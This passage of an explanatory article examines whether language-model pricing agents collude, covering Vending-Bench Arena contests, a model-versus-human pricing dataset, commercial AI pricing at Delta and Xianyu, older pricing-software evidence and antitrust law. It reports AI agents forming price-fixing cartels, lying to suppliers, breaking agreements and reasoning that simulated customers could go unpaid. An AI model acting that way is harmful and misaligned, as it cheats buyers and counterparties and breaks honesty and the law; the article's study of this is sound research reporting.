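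Anthropic links the collusion to how similarly its agents behave, but similarity can also ruin cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all chose the same strategy, defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

*Vending-Bench 2* simulates a business in much more detail. It was made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated and real businesses. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Sales depend on the season, the weather and the day of the week as well as on price. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or collaborate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own bank balance.

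Some models formed cartels in this setting. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised one in an early Arena contest, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five later contests between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

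In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. A model that discounts harm to simulated customers might be more careful with real ones, so it is harder to apply these results to a real shop.

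Talking makes it easier for agents to choose a common price, but they still have an incentive to undercut it, and their agreements did not always hold. In a contest in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one of the three models broke 11 agreements and the other two broke three in total.

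Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three newer models did not collude. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three newer models did lie to suppliers. Each ended the year with 12 to 27 percent less money in the Arena than when it ran a machine without rivals, as would be expected if they were competing for customers.

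These results weaken an argument that Fish and colleagues make from an earlier Andon Labs experiment, in which language models used messages to collude. Fish and colleagues suggest that high prices might therefore be even more pronounced in real markets than in their own simulation, which had no messages. That may hold for Opus 4.6 or Opus 5, but apparently not for Opus 5.5. But a model that refuses to join a cartel can still match its rivals' prices without exchanging messages. Andon Labs reports offers and agreements but no competitive benchmark, so its results cannot show how close the remaining prices were to the Nash level.

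### Comparing models with people

Jun Yeong Lee's dataset *Bertrand_AI*, published in May 2026, allows a direct comparison between language models and human sellers in a laboratory market. It repeats an earlier experiment by Lee and Hoffman with language models in place of the human participants. In each group, three competing sellers set prices for 30 rounds under one of six conditions, which differ in how often the sellers can communicate. Half of the groups consist of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half consist of three copies of Gemini. There are 240 groups, 20 for each combination of condition and group type. The dataset includes every price and chat message, along with a one-sentence reason for each price.

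The published description gives no results, so it is not yet clear whether the models charged more than people did or needed less conversation to do so. The description also dates the simulations to March and April 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.6 existed, so either the date or the model name must be wrong. Only Gemini plays against copies of itself, so any difference between the single-model and mixed groups could come from mixing models or simply from the presence of Claude and GPT-4o.

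### Where firms use generative AI to set prices

Anthropic gave Claude full authority over prices in Project Vend, a small but real shop. People appear to have a larger role in the better-known commercial uses.

Delta Air Lines announced in November 2024 that Fetcherr, an Israeli start-up, was managing prices for 1 percent of the airline's domestic schedule, according to AJC (2025), an Atlanta newspaper. After three US senators raised concerns, Delta replied that the tool uses aggregated data to support its analysts, according to PYMNTS's *Delta Says AI Speeds up Market Analysis to Price Airfares*. By that account, analysts still help set fares, but it is unclear how often they overrule the tool. Delta also denied that it has used, is testing or plans to use individual prices based on personal data, as quoted in Wessler (2025), *Delta Air Lines Responds to Concerns Over AI Pricing Practices*.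 A second group of lawmakers complained in a November 2025 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), that Delta had failed to answer any of the senators' substantive questions.

That dispute is mainly about whether Delta charges different passengers different prices, and neither side presents evidence that airlines are coordinating. Fetcherr's other airline clients include Azul, Royal Air Maroc, Virgin Atlantic, Viva Aerobus and WestJet, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Cao and Hu's theory of how a common model can keep prices high requires a shared supplier, but it also requires that competing sellers receive similar recommendations and that the supplier retrains the model on their results. These airlines are based in different countries and compete on only some routes. A commercial pricing engine may also work quite differently from a chatbot that reads a prompt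 and a price history.

Xianyu, China's largest platform for second-hand sales between individuals, uses a language model to help sellers price their items. *LLP* (2025), by Xianyu's researchers, describes how the system finds similar items on the platform and then suggests a price for the new listing. The system can take account of details that ordinary statistical models miss, such as a used phone's 85 percent battery health. Sellers still set the prices themselves. A person selling one used phone also has little opportunity to punish a rival or build up a common price over hundreds of rounds, so the repeated duopoly is a poor model of this market.

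Researchers cannot yet check the simulations against market data. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had begun using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

### Evidence from older pricing software

The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which used earlier kinds of pricing software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found in 2024 that the software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This suggests that the programs' reactions to each other mattered, because software that was only better at finding profitable prices should have raised a station's margin even when its rival didn't use it.

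Keppo and colleagues cite the German study as a sign that coordination may require similar algorithms. The study's finding doesn't establish this, because two stations that both use pricing software may use different programs. Fish and colleagues cite broader evidence from Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better knowledge of customers could produce that result without any change in how firms compete.

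### The problem of proving an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the European Union targets coordination between firms, not high prices as such. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Two sellers who each tell a language model to maximise long-run profit have exchanged no promises, and neither may know that the resulting price is above the competitive level. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that this could make such cases very difficult to prosecute. In 2026 remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a criminal-enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He added that a company has no serious compliance programme if no one there understands how its pricing technology works. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse, but the sellers' independent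 decisions still do not amount to an agreement.

The vending-machine cartels would be easier legal cases. If real firms' agents had sent those emails, a prosecutor would have evidence of an offer, an acceptance and a price, and the dispute would be over whether the firms were responsible for agreements made through their software. Authorities can also pursue the exchange of information that makes coordination possible. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Justice Department did this in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

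Sceptics can reasonably object that simplified market simulations are weak grounds for new rules, because the results change with details that a law could hardly specify, such as which model a firm uses and how its prompt is worded. A rule designed around GPT-4 might burden firms whose newer agents compete rather than collude.

Keppo and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that high prices harm buyers whatever reasoning produced them, so regulators can judge outcomes without understanding the model. But to do that, they need to know the competitive price. For a flight from Atlanta to New York, a regulator would have to estimate that price, partly from sales at prices the software had set.
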